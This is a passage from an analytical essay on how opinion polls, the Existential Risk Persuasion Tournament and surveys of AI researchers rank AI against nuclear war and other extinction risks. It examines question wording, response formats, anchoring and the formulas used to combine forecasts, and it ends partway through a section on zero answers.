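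Respondents did not give probabilities in answer to any of these questions, so the percentages don't measure how much more likely they think one risk is than another. If everyone thought nuclear war was slightly more likely than AI to end humanity, 100% of respondents would choose nuclear war in a single-choice poll.

In a separate Rethink Priorities survey that Elsey and Moss cite, Americans estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, although the most common was about 1%. In 2023, AI researchers gave 5% for a broader outcome with no deadline. The public can therefore rank AI well below other risks and still give it a higher probability than researchers do. Such numbers may depend heavily on how the question is asked. The XPT's organisers tested this on 912 graduates, and other researchers tested it by comparing "extinct" with "wiped out".

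### How grouping the dangers changes the winner

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 Britons whether human extinction was more likely to result from technology (e.g. AI or nuclear weaponry) or from an environmental cause (e.g. climate change or an asteroid). Of these, 51% chose an environmental cause, 27% chose technology, and the rest didn't know. When the same people chose up to three specific causes, nuclear war came first with 43%, one point ahead of climate change, even though technology had been the less popular category.

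These answers are consistent, because the environmental group contained more dangers. For every 100 people, climate change, asteroids, volcanoes and tsunamis, dying bees and solar flares received a total of 113 choices, while nuclear war and AI received 50. This ratio of a little over two to one is close to the result when people chose between the two groups.

Elsey and Moss's results show the same effect. Climate change led when the categories were separate, but when they combined war with weapons of mass destruction, and climate change with pollution and other environmental problems, the war group led by 75% to 65%.

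A broad label can also make people forget what it covers. In a YouGov survey in early 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and in 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned about them alone. Opinion may have changed in three years, but the difference fits the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about.

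Grouping similar dangers changes AI's rank by one or two places. YouGov's 2023 list had separate entries for nuclear weapons and world war, which are partly the same fear, and merging them would have moved AI from fifth to fourth for concern. But merging other dangers could not put AI first in any of these polls, because in each one at least two dangers of different kinds already ranked above it on their own.

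### Whether AI has climbed

The longest series comes from Britain. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most* reported the 2016 results, and its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported the mid-2023 results. Respondents in all three polls in the table could choose up to three answers.

| Britain | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI | Nuclear war's lead over AI |
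|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% | 33 points |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% | 36 points |
| Mid-2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% | 38 points |

AI rose from joint seventh of ten in January 2022 to joint fifth in 2023, level with the bees dying out. The share of respondents choosing AI more than tripled between 2016 and 2023, a gain of 12 percentage points, but nuclear war gained 17 points and so widened its lead. As a ratio, the lead shrank from nearly eight to one to just over three to one. Nuclear war's share had risen further by January 2025, when about two-thirds of Britons chose it, according to Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*.

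The share of Britons who wanted the government to develop contingency plans for threats from robots and AI also rose 37 points between 2016 and 2023, to 64%. That put AI level with volcanoes and tsunamis but well behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which were all above 80%.

Most of the 2026 polls are about AI alone. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, and 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. When asked for their top two issues, just 6% named AI, but that question compared AI only with other political issues.

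The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,064 American adults that Politico commissioned in September. In it, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), from early October, gives a higher figure in its headline.

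The three polls used different thresholds, so the rise from 27% to almost 75% in four months doesn't necessarily show a surge in concern. The percentages count people who said extinction was "likely" in the first poll, at least a moderate risk in the second, and something that AI "could" threaten in the third. A person who puts the chance at 10% might reasonably say no to the first and yes to the other two.

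Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to change, and their results are mixed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that 61% of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Concern had dipped in between, with MarketingProfs reporting a YouGov figure of 36% for all adults in late 2024, down from 46% in April 2023.

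Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks more general feelings about AI in daily life. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026.

The Existential Risk Observatory comes closer to measuring a change in how the risks rank. In each survey, its researchers asked about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted how many mentioned AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The last increase, from about 45 people to about 72, is too large for chance to be a good explanation.

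AI competes with other dangers for a place on these lists, so a rise in its share means more than a rise in concern about AI alone. But the Observatory published only AI's share, and AI could have gained mentions without overtaking any other danger. If Americans otherwise answered like the Britons in Elsey and Moss's survey, AI's 24% would put it about level with asteroids and other cosmic events, and well behind pandemics. The Observatory's researcher called the method rough and said that some participants had not taken every question seriously.

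Other fears have grown too. YouGov found in 2026 that 53% of Britons thought another world war likely within five to ten years, up 12 points since April 2025. AI has clearly risen from near-obscurity in 2016, but none of these 2026 figures shows where the public ranks it among the causes of extinction.

### An independent check or an echo of the news

The polls would be independent evidence against putting AI first if ordinary people reached their ranking without help from specialists. The main reason to doubt that independence is that the answers closely follow events. When YouGov repeated its January poll soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while every other cause was effectively unchanged. AI's jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

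The same thing may have happened in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had set off a national argument, and Politico's pollsters began their interviews four days after the article appeared. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came out after a week of such warnings.

But following the news can be reasonable. An invasion by a nuclear-armed state is a good reason to think nuclear war more likely, and Ord also judged in 2024 that nuclear risk had risen. The poll can't distinguish people who reacted sensibly to the invasion from people who merely repeated the headlines, because both would have given the same answer.

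The COVID-19 results are harder to explain if people just repeat the news. After almost two years of coverage, the share of Britons who chose a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's polling had risen only from 27% in 2016 to 30%, a change within the margin of error. Support for government plans against pandemics rose 11 points over the same period, to 84%. Britons seem to have concluded that pandemics deserve preparation, but not that one would kill everyone.

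Asteroids are one of the few risks where the public's ranking can be checked against physical evidence. In the 2025 American polls, more people chose an asteroid than AI. That choice could be defensible, because the question had no deadline and a large impact becomes much more likely over millions of years. But when Elsey and Moss set a limit of 100 years, a quarter of Britons still named a cosmic event, more than twice as many as named AI.

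If Ord's estimate for asteroids is right, the risk from AI would have to be less than 1/500 of even Fodor's sceptical figure to fall below the risk from asteroids. News coverage probably doesn't explain the mistake of ranking asteroids above AI, since asteroids rarely dominate the news. Films may explain it better, which would mean that familiarity from any source, not just the news, shapes much of how people answer.

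People who are more familiar with AI worry about it more. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains some of this difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI. Nuclear weapons concerned 70% of the frequent users and 69% of those who never used AI tools, so they ranked above AI in both groups, by 7 points and 32 points respectively.

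The public's views are also becoming less independent of AI specialists' views. Before 2023, most people had heard little from specialists about extinction, and very few thought of AI as a likely cause. They have heard a great deal since then. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. If AI ranks first in a future poll, the specialists' warnings may be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence that they were right.

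The familiarity explanation therefore fits the polls better, though COVID-19 shows that it is incomplete. The public's low ranking of AI is weak evidence that the risk is low. Its high ranking of nuclear war deserves somewhat more weight, because the XPT superforecasters also thought nuclear war was likelier than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Few people answering an online poll will have considered whether anyone in a remote place would survive. If many of them took "human extinction" to mean enormous destruction, they and the superforecasters may have given much the same answer.

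## Experiments on how the question is asked

Most of the polls asked people to pick or rate dangers, so AI's low rank in them didn't depend on how well people handle small numbers. The XPT and the surveys of AI researchers asked for probabilities, which can change greatly with the form of the question. In one experiment, the same people put the chance of human extinction at 1 in 20 and later at 1 in 15 million. A change like that could reorder the risks only if it affected some more than others.

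### The 1-in-X experiment

Alongside the tournament, the XPT's organisers put some of its questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. They recruited the graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked for answers in percentages. The median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this raised the question of whether the organisers could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

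The organisers then surveyed the same sample again with a different form, which listed ten events with known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. After reading these examples, people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median for 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Fall |
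|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| AI figure divided by total | 40% | 50% | |

The estimated risk fell by almost six orders of magnitude, while AI's share of the total rose only from roughly 40% to 50%. The graduates' beliefs about AI risk can hardly have changed by a factor of 600,000 between the two surveys, so at least one of the AI figures must be a very poor measure of those beliefs.

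The experiment doesn't show whether AI kept its rank, because Karger gave the interviewers 1-in-X medians for total extinction and for AI but not for nuclear war or pathogens. The organisers had asked the public about nuclear war in percentages, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* lists 480 public answers to one such question. The graduates' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 2%, the same as for AI, so even a slight difference in how the 1-in-X format affected the two estimates would have broken the tie.

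The new form also replaced percentages with odds and showed people examples of rare events before they answered, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the result. In an online discussion of the finding, one commenter expected the odds alone to have a large effect, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. Another thought the examples mattered more and suggested testing the changes separately. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see everyday examples as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

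Research on how people read risks suggests that the format has some effect of its own. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that people generally find a 5% chance less risky than a chance of 1 in 20. Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller number when writing odds. But this difference in perceived risk is too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop, so the examples probably caused most of it.

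A later run supports the same conclusion. Karger's team removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger was unsure whether they didn't understand small probabilities or were trying to say that the risk is as low as the form allows. Either way, a person who answers like that would give AI, nuclear war and asteroids the same number, so their answers wouldn't rank the risks.

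### When a distortion can change the order

Suppose a form distorts everyone's answers by the same rule, f, and that f is increasing, meaning that a larger probability always comes out larger than a smaller one. If the number of respondents is odd, the medians keep their order. The proof takes two lines:

1. An increasing f leaves the answers in the same sequence, so the middle answer stays in the middle: median(f(x)) = f(median(x)).
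2. If median(AI) > median(nuclear), it follows that f(median(AI)) > f(median(nuclear)), and the same holds with the risks swapped.

Means are not protected in this way. In the invented example below, the distortion takes the square root of each probability, so 1% becomes 10% and 49% becomes 70%.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, undistorted | 1% | 1% | 49% | 1% | 17% |
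| Nuclear war, undistorted | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AI, distorted | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Nuclear war, distorted | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Nuclear war has the higher median both before and after the distortion. AI's mean is one point higher than nuclear war's before and ten points lower after, because the square root shrinks the advantage of the one very high answer. With an even number of people, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so the ranking by median can also flip, but only if the medians are close and the middle answers are far apart.

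A distortion that can't change the order of the risks can still change the gap between them. In the example, nuclear war's lead shrinks from 16:1 to 4:1 when measured by the medians. So a shared distortion could have widened or narrowed Ord's 100:1 ratio between AI and nuclear war without AI losing its lead.

If the new form changed every person's estimate of every risk by the same rule, the graduates' median for nuclear war should also have been 1 in 30 million, because it matched their median for AI when they answered in percentages. Any other figure would mean that the rule differed between risks or between people.

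A new form can change which risk has the higher median if it affects people differently, even if it changes all of each person's answers by the same factor. Suppose three people put AI at 1%, 6% and 20%, and nuclear war at 4%, 5% and 10%. AI has the higher median, 6% to 5%. If a new form leads only the second person to divide both answers by 1,000, the medians become 1% for AI and 4% for nuclear war. Each person still ranks the two risks in the same order, so within-person rankings are the safest measure when people react to a form in different ways.

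Asking for odds can also violate the requirement that f be increasing. Schneider and colleagues warn that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the rarer event is more likely because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes the same mistake when filling in X would report their ranking in reverse.

### Wordings that name a mechanism

Grace and colleagues tested wordings in their 2023 survey of AI researchers by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question.

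| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version should have drawn answers no higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in catastrophe, and neither version sets a deadline. Yet its median was twice as high. Naming a clear mechanism seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion, because 5% and 10% are popular round answers and a small shift among respondents can move the median from one to the other.

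Adding a 100-year deadline did not change the median and slightly lowered the mean. Some researchers may expect that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century, so the deadline makes little difference. Others may not have thought much about the deadline.

Adding detail to a question can raise estimates too. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 when they asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58% of deaths. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%, about a quarter more. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%, an increase of about two-thirds.

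This kind of distortion could reorder risks if, for example, a questionnaire described several routes to an AI catastrophe but only named nuclear war. The effects in these two studies are modest, though. Ord's table puts AI ahead of engineered pandemics by 3 to 1, so AI would stay ahead even if its figure were halved to undo an effect like the one among the researchers. On the XPT superforecasters' question about a global catastrophe, AI trails nuclear war by 1.9 to 1, so doubling the AI figure would be just enough to move it ahead of nuclear war.

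Breaking a risk into steps that must all happen usually lowers the estimate instead, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together. In a comment under *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo recommended splitting the XPT's extinction questions this way and guessed that the resulting risk would be much lower. Grilo also suspected that many forecasters pictured 99% or 99.99% of people dying, which falls short of the tournament's definition of extinction. If so, questions about the stages between those death tolls and extinction would probably reduce the nuclear figure more than the AI figure, since RAND's team could find no way for a nuclear war to reach the last survivors.

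Some changes of wording make no detectable difference. In July 2018, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study of 395 Americans, asked some people how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely they were to "be wiped out". The answers did not differ significantly. The median estimates across both groups were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The study asked only about extinction in general, so "wiped out" might still favour a violent cause such as nuclear war in a question about particular dangers.

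The same study describes a 2017 survey in which Spencer Greenberg asked two online samples, each of more than 200 people, an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years. One sample's median was 1% and the other's was 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. Greenberg offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. On a scale like that, when a group is divided between "tiny" and "about 1%", a few people changing their answers can move the median from one to the other. Part of the drop in the 1-in-X experiment could have a similar cause, although that experiment asked the same people twice and the drop appeared in both medians.

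How a question describes AI's arrival matters more than whether it says "extinct" or "wiped out". Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. A researcher with 2116 in mind has less reason to expect an AI catastrophe by 2100 than one with 2047 in mind. This effect applies only to AI, because nuclear weapons already exist.

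### Anchors, tiny numbers and fifty-fifty

Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it in front of their subjects, and asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. Although the number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant, the median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

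An anchor that applies to all the risks, such as a list with lightning at 1 in 300,000, will tend to move all the estimates in the same direction. An anchor that applies to only one risk is more likely to change the ranking. The XPT's background reading gave earlier estimates for AI that were mostly 5%, which could have kept AI high in the ranking if forecasters saw smaller estimates for nuclear risk. The earlier estimates could also have held AI forecasts down. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme opinion and had not wanted to go above it.

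Compression of small probabilities is a more general problem. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from about 40 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower range than the real figures. This compression acts roughly like a common f, so it would not change the order of the causes. But the researchers also found errors particular to each cause. People overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated quiet ones. For example, they judged homicide more common than diabetes, which killed more people.

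The polls suggest that AI extinction is too abstract to frighten much of the public, who haven't read much about it, but that a growing minority sees it as the most dramatic of the usual risks. Specialists have vivid stories about both AI and nuclear war. So the direction of the error isn't obvious, but the 1978 study shows that such errors can be large enough for people to rank causes of death in the wrong order even when official statistics exist.

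Whole-number percentages compress small risks even further. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, people could type any percentage, but only 5% gave an answer between 0 and 1% for the risk over the next 50 years. More than a third typed 0 and about a fifth typed 1. The XPT superforecasters' estimates for extinction by 2100, 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war, would both round to 0 at the nearest whole percent, so AI would no longer rank above nuclear war.

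Respondents who type 1% may also mean something other than one chance in a hundred. A commenter on the 2018 study described a person who agrees with experts that an event has a one-in-a-million chance, but has forgotten the number and types 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. That person could truthfully report being very confident. The study's respondents reported a median confidence of 80 out of 100 in their 50-year estimates, though 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

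People who have no idea how likely something is often answer 50%. Psychologists noticed unexpectedly many answers of 50% in surveys that asked for the chance of unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. In two studies, they compared open questions with a scale that listed possible answers, and the excess disappeared when people had the list. Some people answering the open questions seem to have used 50% to mean "fifty-fifty, who knows".

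Answering 50% to mean "no idea" is likely to inflate estimates of unfamiliar risks most. Suppose 90% of respondents put AI at 5% and the other 10%, who have no idea, write 50%. The mean is 9.5%. If all of them feel they know something about nuclear war and put it at 8%, AI has the higher mean even though everyone with an opinion on AI put nuclear war higher. The medians, 5% for AI and 8% for nuclear war, are in the right order. A 50% answer can also be a considered estimate. Irving, who has thought about the subject for years, gives about that figure for AI.

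The habit can also affect estimates built from several steps. An XPT participant speculated that people who work through a long chain of conditions drift towards 50% at each step because they can't picture the later steps clearly. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%. The estimate would then depend more on the number of steps than on anything known about AI.

### Whether specialists are less affected

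The participants in the 1-in-X experiment were graduates who had probably spent minutes on the question. Karger said in 2024 that the organisers had not yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or domain experts, so the reasons to think specialists would do better are only indirect.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team but expected it to be smaller in the tournament. The employee argued that most of the experts had already formed considered views, so the form of the question would influence them less, and that superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public is. A sceptic accepted both points but replied that a smaller effect could still be huge, and imagined odds lowering superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. Under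 those assumptions, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction becomes about 1 in 260,000 and the AI specialists' 3% becomes about 1 in 330,000, which would make the specialists slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

Being able to give very small percentages evidently doesn't stop people's estimates from changing with the form of the question. The graduates' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, yet their figure for 2100 fell sharply when the form changed. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for 2030, so they don't treat 1% as the lowest possible answer, but that doesn't show that their figure for 2100 would stay the same if the form changed.

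Seniority doesn't offer much protection either. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean towards a lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, Khan answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That would be a high estimate for many AI researchers, but Khan seems to have meant it to be reassuring.

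Months of discussion might help people settle on numbers they mean, or might make a remote danger feel more likely. Morris describes research in which people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. If that happened in the XPT, forecasts for AI and nuclear war, which participants debated at length, should have risen relative to those for pathogens, which they did not debate at length. Instead, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI specialists. Karger warned against reading much into this, partly because news during those months could also have lowered the forecasts, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that discussion alone inflated the AI figure.

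However much the form of the question affects the estimates, the superforecasters' ranking is less likely to change than the experts'. The same superforecasters estimated the risks from AI and nuclear war, so a form that lowers both estimates by a similar factor leaves AI first for extinction. The expert estimates come from separate groups, and the AI specialists' 3% is about 5.5 times the nuclear specialists' 0.55%. The order would flip if a change of form lowered the AI specialists' estimate by a factor more than 5.5 times as large as the factor for the nuclear specialists. That could happen if nuclear specialists are more used to thinking about rare accidents, though nobody has tested this.

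The AI researchers' 5% deserves more suspicion than either XPT figure. Many of the researchers had thought little about the subject before the survey, they answered in percentages, and adding one detail to the question doubled their median.

### Attempts at a better question

The XPT's designers had anticipated part of the problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a proposal written a few months before the tournament, lists ten challenges in forecasting existential risk. One is that questions must have response options that let people express differences between very small probabilities. Another is that even professionals need practice with probabilities below 1%, which the proposal suggests giving them in simulated worlds.

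After the tournament, the institute planned to study how well people handle very small probabilities. Morris describes one test of whether top forecasters' judgments of very unlikely events are consistent, and another that asks them for probabilities in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. The institute also began asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Morris notes that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of the precautionary principle would treat the smaller figure as the larger one.

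Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, doubted that the two mistakes are equally common. People rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they are much more likely to overstate such a risk as 0.001% than to understate a 0.001% risk as 0.000001%. Pinsent proposed asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number. Pinsent also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts all biological extinction risk at 1% and natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that they had attributed 80% of that risk to natural pandemics, and could then revise their answers.

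By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for the institute on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability, and had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though the pattern might not hold up. The experiment tests question formats on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges, on the assumption that formats that work for those will also work for extinction.

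Karger demonstrated the idea on Luisa Rodriguez, who first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This single case shows that examples can raise estimates as well as lower them, and can make them more accurate. But deaths from lightning and from stings are closely comparable, and knowing how often lightning kills people barely helps a forecaster estimate the risk from AI.

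*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), also by researchers at the institute, compares two question formats. In one, people give the chance that a quantity will pass a given value, and in the other, they give the value that matches a given chance. The study's 1,147 participants answered forecasting questions in five surveys, and the fifth repeated the first survey's questions with the formats reversed. The comparison is of limited help here because extinction isn't a quantity that can take a range of values. In the published account of the XPT, Karger and colleagues concede that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

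In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, but argues that analysts can also collect it in forms other than probabilities.

Researchers could rank the risks without asking for probabilities. They could ask superforecasters and specialists whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause human extinction by 2100, and repeat the question for each pair of risks. Nobody would have to choose between 0.1% and 1 in 30 million, so compression, rounding and misread odds could not affect the result. Vivid wording could still affect it, as could the decision to count an AI-designed virus under AI or under pandemics.

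## Combining the same answers in different ways

Until someone runs a survey like that, researchers have to derive a group's ranking from its members' probability estimates. The formula for combining them matters because people disagree enormously about AI.

### The formulas and what they assume

Suppose n people give a risk the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

| Formula | How to calculate it | Explanation of the disagreement that suits it |
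|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | One person is right, and everyone is equally likely to be that person |
| Median | Sort the answers and take the middle one, or the mean of the middle two | Most people are roughly right, and the size of an extreme answer carries no information |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the k lowest and k highest answers, then take the mean of the remaining n − 2k | A few answers at each end are mistakes |
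| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | People err by factors, so ten times too high is as likely as ten times too low |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). Take O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Turn it back into a probability, O ÷ (1 + O) | People err by factors in the odds, because each has weighed the evidence a little differently |

The last formula uses odds because the plain geometric mean of probabilities gives inconsistent results. Suppose four people forecast an event at 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The plain geometric mean is 32%. Their forecasts that the event will not happen should be 90%, 70%, 60% and 10%, which have a plain geometric mean of 44%. The two means should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 76%. The odds of the event are 0.11, 0.43, 0.67 and 9, and their geometric mean is 0.73, which converts back to a probability of 42%. The same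 method gives 58% for the event not happening, so the two results add up to 100%. For probabilities below 1%, the inconsistency is too small to matter because the odds and the probability are almost the same number.

### An example in which the formula decides

Here are five invented people who disagree about AI far more than about nuclear war.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
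|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

| Formula | AI | Nuclear war | First place and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0% | 0.4% | AI, 21 to 1 |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.2% | Nuclear war, 4 to 1 |
| Trimmed mean (highest and lowest dropped) | 0.05% | 0.27% | Nuclear war, 5 to 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.11% | 0.25% | Nuclear war, 2 to 1 |
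| Geometric mean of odds | 0.13% | 0.25% | Nuclear war, 2 to 1 |

AI ranks first by the mean only because of Person 5's answer, and would still rank first if that answer fell from 40% to 2%. With the geometric mean of odds, Person 5's answer would have to be above 95% to put AI first. No answer from Person 5 could put AI first with the median or the trimmed mean.

If there is a one-in-five chance that Person 5's 40% estimate is right, the risk from AI is at least 8%, far higher than any of the other four's estimates for nuclear war. That would justify ranking AI first for the group, even though four of the five think nuclear war is the bigger danger. Someone who thinks Person 5 is confused should ignore the 40%. Arithmetic can't settle whether to count that estimate.

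### The XPT forecasts under different formulas

In 2024, Vasco Grilo ran this comparison on the XPT's individual forecasts in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The sample combines superforecasters and experts, 163 people for AI and 161 for nuclear war, so the medians differ from those the organisers published for each group. Grilo also converted each forecast probability of extinction by 2100, p, into a yearly risk, a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), since the forecasts span 78 years, counting both 2023 and 2100.

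| Yearly extinction risk | Any cause | AI | Nuclear war | Natural hazards other than disease | AI's lead over nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 0.00006% | 10 to 1 |
| Mean | 0.165% | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 0.0084% | 6 to 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 0.00005% | 6 to 1 |

The geometric mean of odds matches the geometric mean to three figures. Over the full 78 years, the medians are about 1% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war.

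AI ranks first in every row, followed by nuclear war and then natural hazards, but the estimates themselves are much less stable than their order. The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean for both AI and nuclear war, so the estimate for AI stays about six times the estimate for nuclear war under either formula. AI's apparent share of the total risk does change, from 73% with the mean to about 40% with the geometric mean.

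The reversal in the invented example depended on a typical person ranking nuclear war higher and an extreme one ranking AI higher. In the XPT, the median AI forecast was already ten times the median nuclear war forecast. High answers raised the mean to about 16 times the median for nuclear war and 9 times for AI, while low answers pulled down both geometric means, AI's further. Both effects shrink AI's proportional lead, but AI stays well ahead.

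A few individuals still strongly influence the means. The highest yearly forecast for AI, 3.19%, is equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100 and accounts for about 17% of AI's mean. The highest forecast for nuclear war, equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, accounts for about 28% of nuclear war's mean. Without the highest AI forecast, AI's mean would have been about 0.10%, still nearly five times the mean for nuclear war.

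Using yearly risks raises AI's mean slightly relative to those of other risks. A forecast of 92% is less than double a forecast of 50%, but the matching yearly risks differ by a factor of 3.6, so the conversion gives extra weight to very high answers, and the highest answers were about AI. The medians avoid this problem because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order. The mean yearly risks imply means of at least 3.4% for AI and at most 1.7% for nuclear war over the whole period, so AI's mean would be at least twice as high even if the conversion had distorted the comparison as much as possible.

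It is much easier to change which risk ranks first by comparing one risk's mean with another's median. In the XPT, nuclear war's mean (0.0208%) is higher than AI's median (0.0129%), so a table that mixed the two could put nuclear war first. The opposite mistake is at least as tempting, because the 2023 survey of AI researchers has a mean of 16.2% as well as a median of 5%. Comparing that mean with a nuclear median makes AI's lead about three times as large as it would be if both figures were medians.

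Grilo covered only extinction. The formula for combining forecasts could matter more for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, where the superforecasters' medians were 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI. If all 88 superforecasters had given exactly those answers, two of them could have raised AI's mean to match nuclear war's by changing their AI forecasts to 85%. This is only a rough illustration, because real forecasts of nuclear war are spread out too. But nuclear war's first place in that ranking depends on using the median, unlike AI's first place for extinction.

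### What to do with an answer of zero

Seven people, including six superforecasters, gave AI a zero chance of causing extinction by 2100. Ten people, including eight superforecasters, gave nuclear war a zero chance. Grilo left these zeros out of the averages because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposed that the forecasters meant "astronomically low" rather than impossible.

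Putting the zeros back has very different effects on different formulas:

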